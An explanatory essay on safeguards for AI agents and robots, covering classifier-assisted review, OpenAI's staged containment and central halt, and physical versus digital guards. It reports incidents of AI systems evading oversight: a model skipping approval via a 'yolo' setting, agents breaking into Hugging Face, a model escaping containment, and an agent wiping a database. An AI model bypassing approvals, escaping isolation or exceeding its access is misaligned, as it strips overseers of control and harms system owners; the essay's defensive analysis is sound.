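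If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each check takes 15 seconds, a reviewer who approves every action spends more than four hours a day on it. To save time, a company can use a classifier, a model that sorts actions by risk, and send only the risky ones to the reviewer. Suppose the classifier selects 20 actions a day, including 95% of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer stops 90% of the dangerous actions they see. The reviewer then needs only five minutes a day, and the classifier and reviewer together stop 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 86% of dangerous actions. Checking every action would stop 90% if the reviewer stayed equally alert for four hours, which seems unlikely.

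A software agent must not be able to switch off the approval step. In one case that OpenAI's monitor missed, a model started a second session of the company's coding tool with the "yolo" setting, which skips approval requests. It could have done the task without that setting. OpenAI judged the case low severity. A server that refused unapproved actions would have been harder to bypass than a setting in the tool.

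### OpenAI's rules of November 2026

OpenAI's recent rules combine all of these safeguards except physical limits, relying on different ones at different stages. The company had tightened isolation after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* lists stronger sandboxes (closed environments for running untrusted code), network isolation and reduced privileges among the changes. A research model still escaped in September. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese account of the rules, traces the escape to a faulty setting in the service that translates internet names into addresses.

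Under the rules published on 18 November, OpenAI trains its most capable models, called frontier models, without a live internet connection. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) had reported the change in October. OpenAI contains this work with a sandbox that restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine that separates it from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to get past these barriers, which is close to the test suggested earlier of putting a stronger model behind the same limits.

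If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically pages the security team and stops the job. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central halt, which ends a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 日本時事新聞 explains that the halt works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into each program. Most of the 35 seconds is spent waiting for stored permission checks to expire, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room fails, model output stops, as a spring-loaded brake closes when it loses power.

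In September, it took about 168 minutes to detect and stop the model, including up to 15 for detection. With the same detection time and an automatic halt, the total would be just under 16 minutes. Nearly all the remaining delay is in detection, so a faster halt would now help very little.

Even a halt that takes 35 seconds can come too late, since the agent that wiped PocketOS's database needed only nine. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem. If each agent in a team of that size sent a command every ten seconds, the team would send 35,000 commands before the halt took effect. Stopping the model's output also may not stop programs it has already started on other machines. A central halt is therefore useful alongside limits on access, but does not adequately replace them.

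OpenAI loosens its rules as a model approaches release. When employees start using the model, it can access the internet, the company's messages and its source code, and OpenAI relies more on training, classifiers and monitoring. OpenAI describes this step as a large change in risk. Employees who use its coding tool must normally turn on an automatic review that sends risky actions back to them for a decision. For the public release, OpenAI adds outside testing of the most capable models, and it later investigates misuse. It does not think training alone can prevent harm during research, but it has to rely on training more after that stage because customers want agents with access to real systems.

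These safeguards require substantial resources. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks in August and postponed its largest planned run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links the new safeguards to the Hugging Face intrusion and to early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest category of hacking ability.

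OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also borrows from industrial safety. It proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before they continue a large training run. The eventual aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company concedes that it is difficult to be as rigorous about AI, whose behaviour changes unexpectedly as it becomes more capable. Engineers can base a safety case for a pressure switch on records of how often similar switches break, but no such records exist for a newly trained model.

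### Physical guards and their digital counterparts

Many of the digital safeguards have a physical equivalent, but the resemblance is closer for some than for others.

| Physical guard | Digital counterpart | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on speed or force | Limit on rate or spending | An agent may spread its actions over several accounts |
| Fence | Isolated network | A software flaw can open the network to every agent at once |
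| Emergency stop | Halting the model and cancelling its credentials | Stopping usually leaves data intact but may drop a humanoid |
| Gate that cuts the power | Server that refuses an action without approval | A stolen credential can open it from anywhere |
| Pressure relief valve | No close counterpart | The pressure itself opens the valve, without software |
| No close counterpart | Restoring a backup | An injury cannot be rolled back |

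The relief valve is the hardest safeguard to imitate in software. It works without power, a password or a correct reading of the situation, and persuasion has no effect on it. Almost every digital safeguard is a program, which may contain flaws that a good planner can find. The closest equivalents to the valve rely on physics. Examples are an unplugged cable and a data diode, a link that can carry information in only one direction because one end has no transmitter. Both sharply reduce what an agent can do. An AI adviser can receive a plant's readings through a data diode, for example, but cannot send commands back through it.

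With backups and exact copies, an owner can let a software agent try something, then examine and discard the result, which limits the harm from many mistakes. Robots lack this advantage, so their owners have to prevent more accidents in advance.

### Can limits on authority be the main defence?

Narayanan and Kapoor would make limits of this kind the main defence. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risks from AI and expect people and organisations to remain in control. As a precedent, they cite the response to the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. Regulators introduced new curbs, including circuit breakers that pause trading when prices fall too far. These work whatever the reason for the fall, just as a force limit on a robot arm works whatever the reason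 for the arm's movement.

Some researchers on physical AI think such limits are placed at the wrong layer, because they don't prevent harm that takes little force. The same limits can prevent good actions. Chest compressions for someone whose heart has stopped usually need more than 280 newtons and can break ribs, so a robot that keeps to the contact limits couldn't do them properly. A force sensor doesn't measure the patient's condition or the purpose of the act, which determine whether the force is an attack or a rescue.

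Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different objection, that a good enough planner will get past the limits placed on it. OpenAI's experience gives this some support, since a model reached the internet in September even after the company had strengthened its isolation. The barriers may hold against today's models, and having OpenAI's own models try to break out is a sensible way to check, but this cannot show what ways out a more capable successor would find.

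These objections apply to robots and software agents to different degrees. A robot's planner can't make its motors stronger or its body heavier, so escape is a minor problem for limits built into the hardware. The wrong-layer objection is much more serious for robots, because an action's force and speed are poor guides to whether it is wise. That objection is weaker for software agents, because permissions can specify the record, the recipient and the amount of money, which cover much of what makes a decision harmful. Escape is a bigger problem with software agents, because permissions exist only as software and an agent may be able to change or bypass them.

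The most useful additions to a robot's force limit are checks on what the robot handles and where it puts things. A locked medicine cabinet is often better, because it works even if the robot misreads a label. For a software agent, the owner should put the permission system, backups and spending cap where the agent's own login cannot reach them, and test these safeguards with the strongest available model. Training is worthwhile in both cases, because fewer dangerous attempts mean fewer chances for a limit to fail.

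A robot with a network connection needs both kinds of protection. If its planner can edit the top-speed setting, the 129-kilogram machine has the weaknesses of a software agent. The maker can avoid this by fitting a smaller motor or by storing the speed limit in a separate controller that accepts changes only from someone standing beside the robot with a key.
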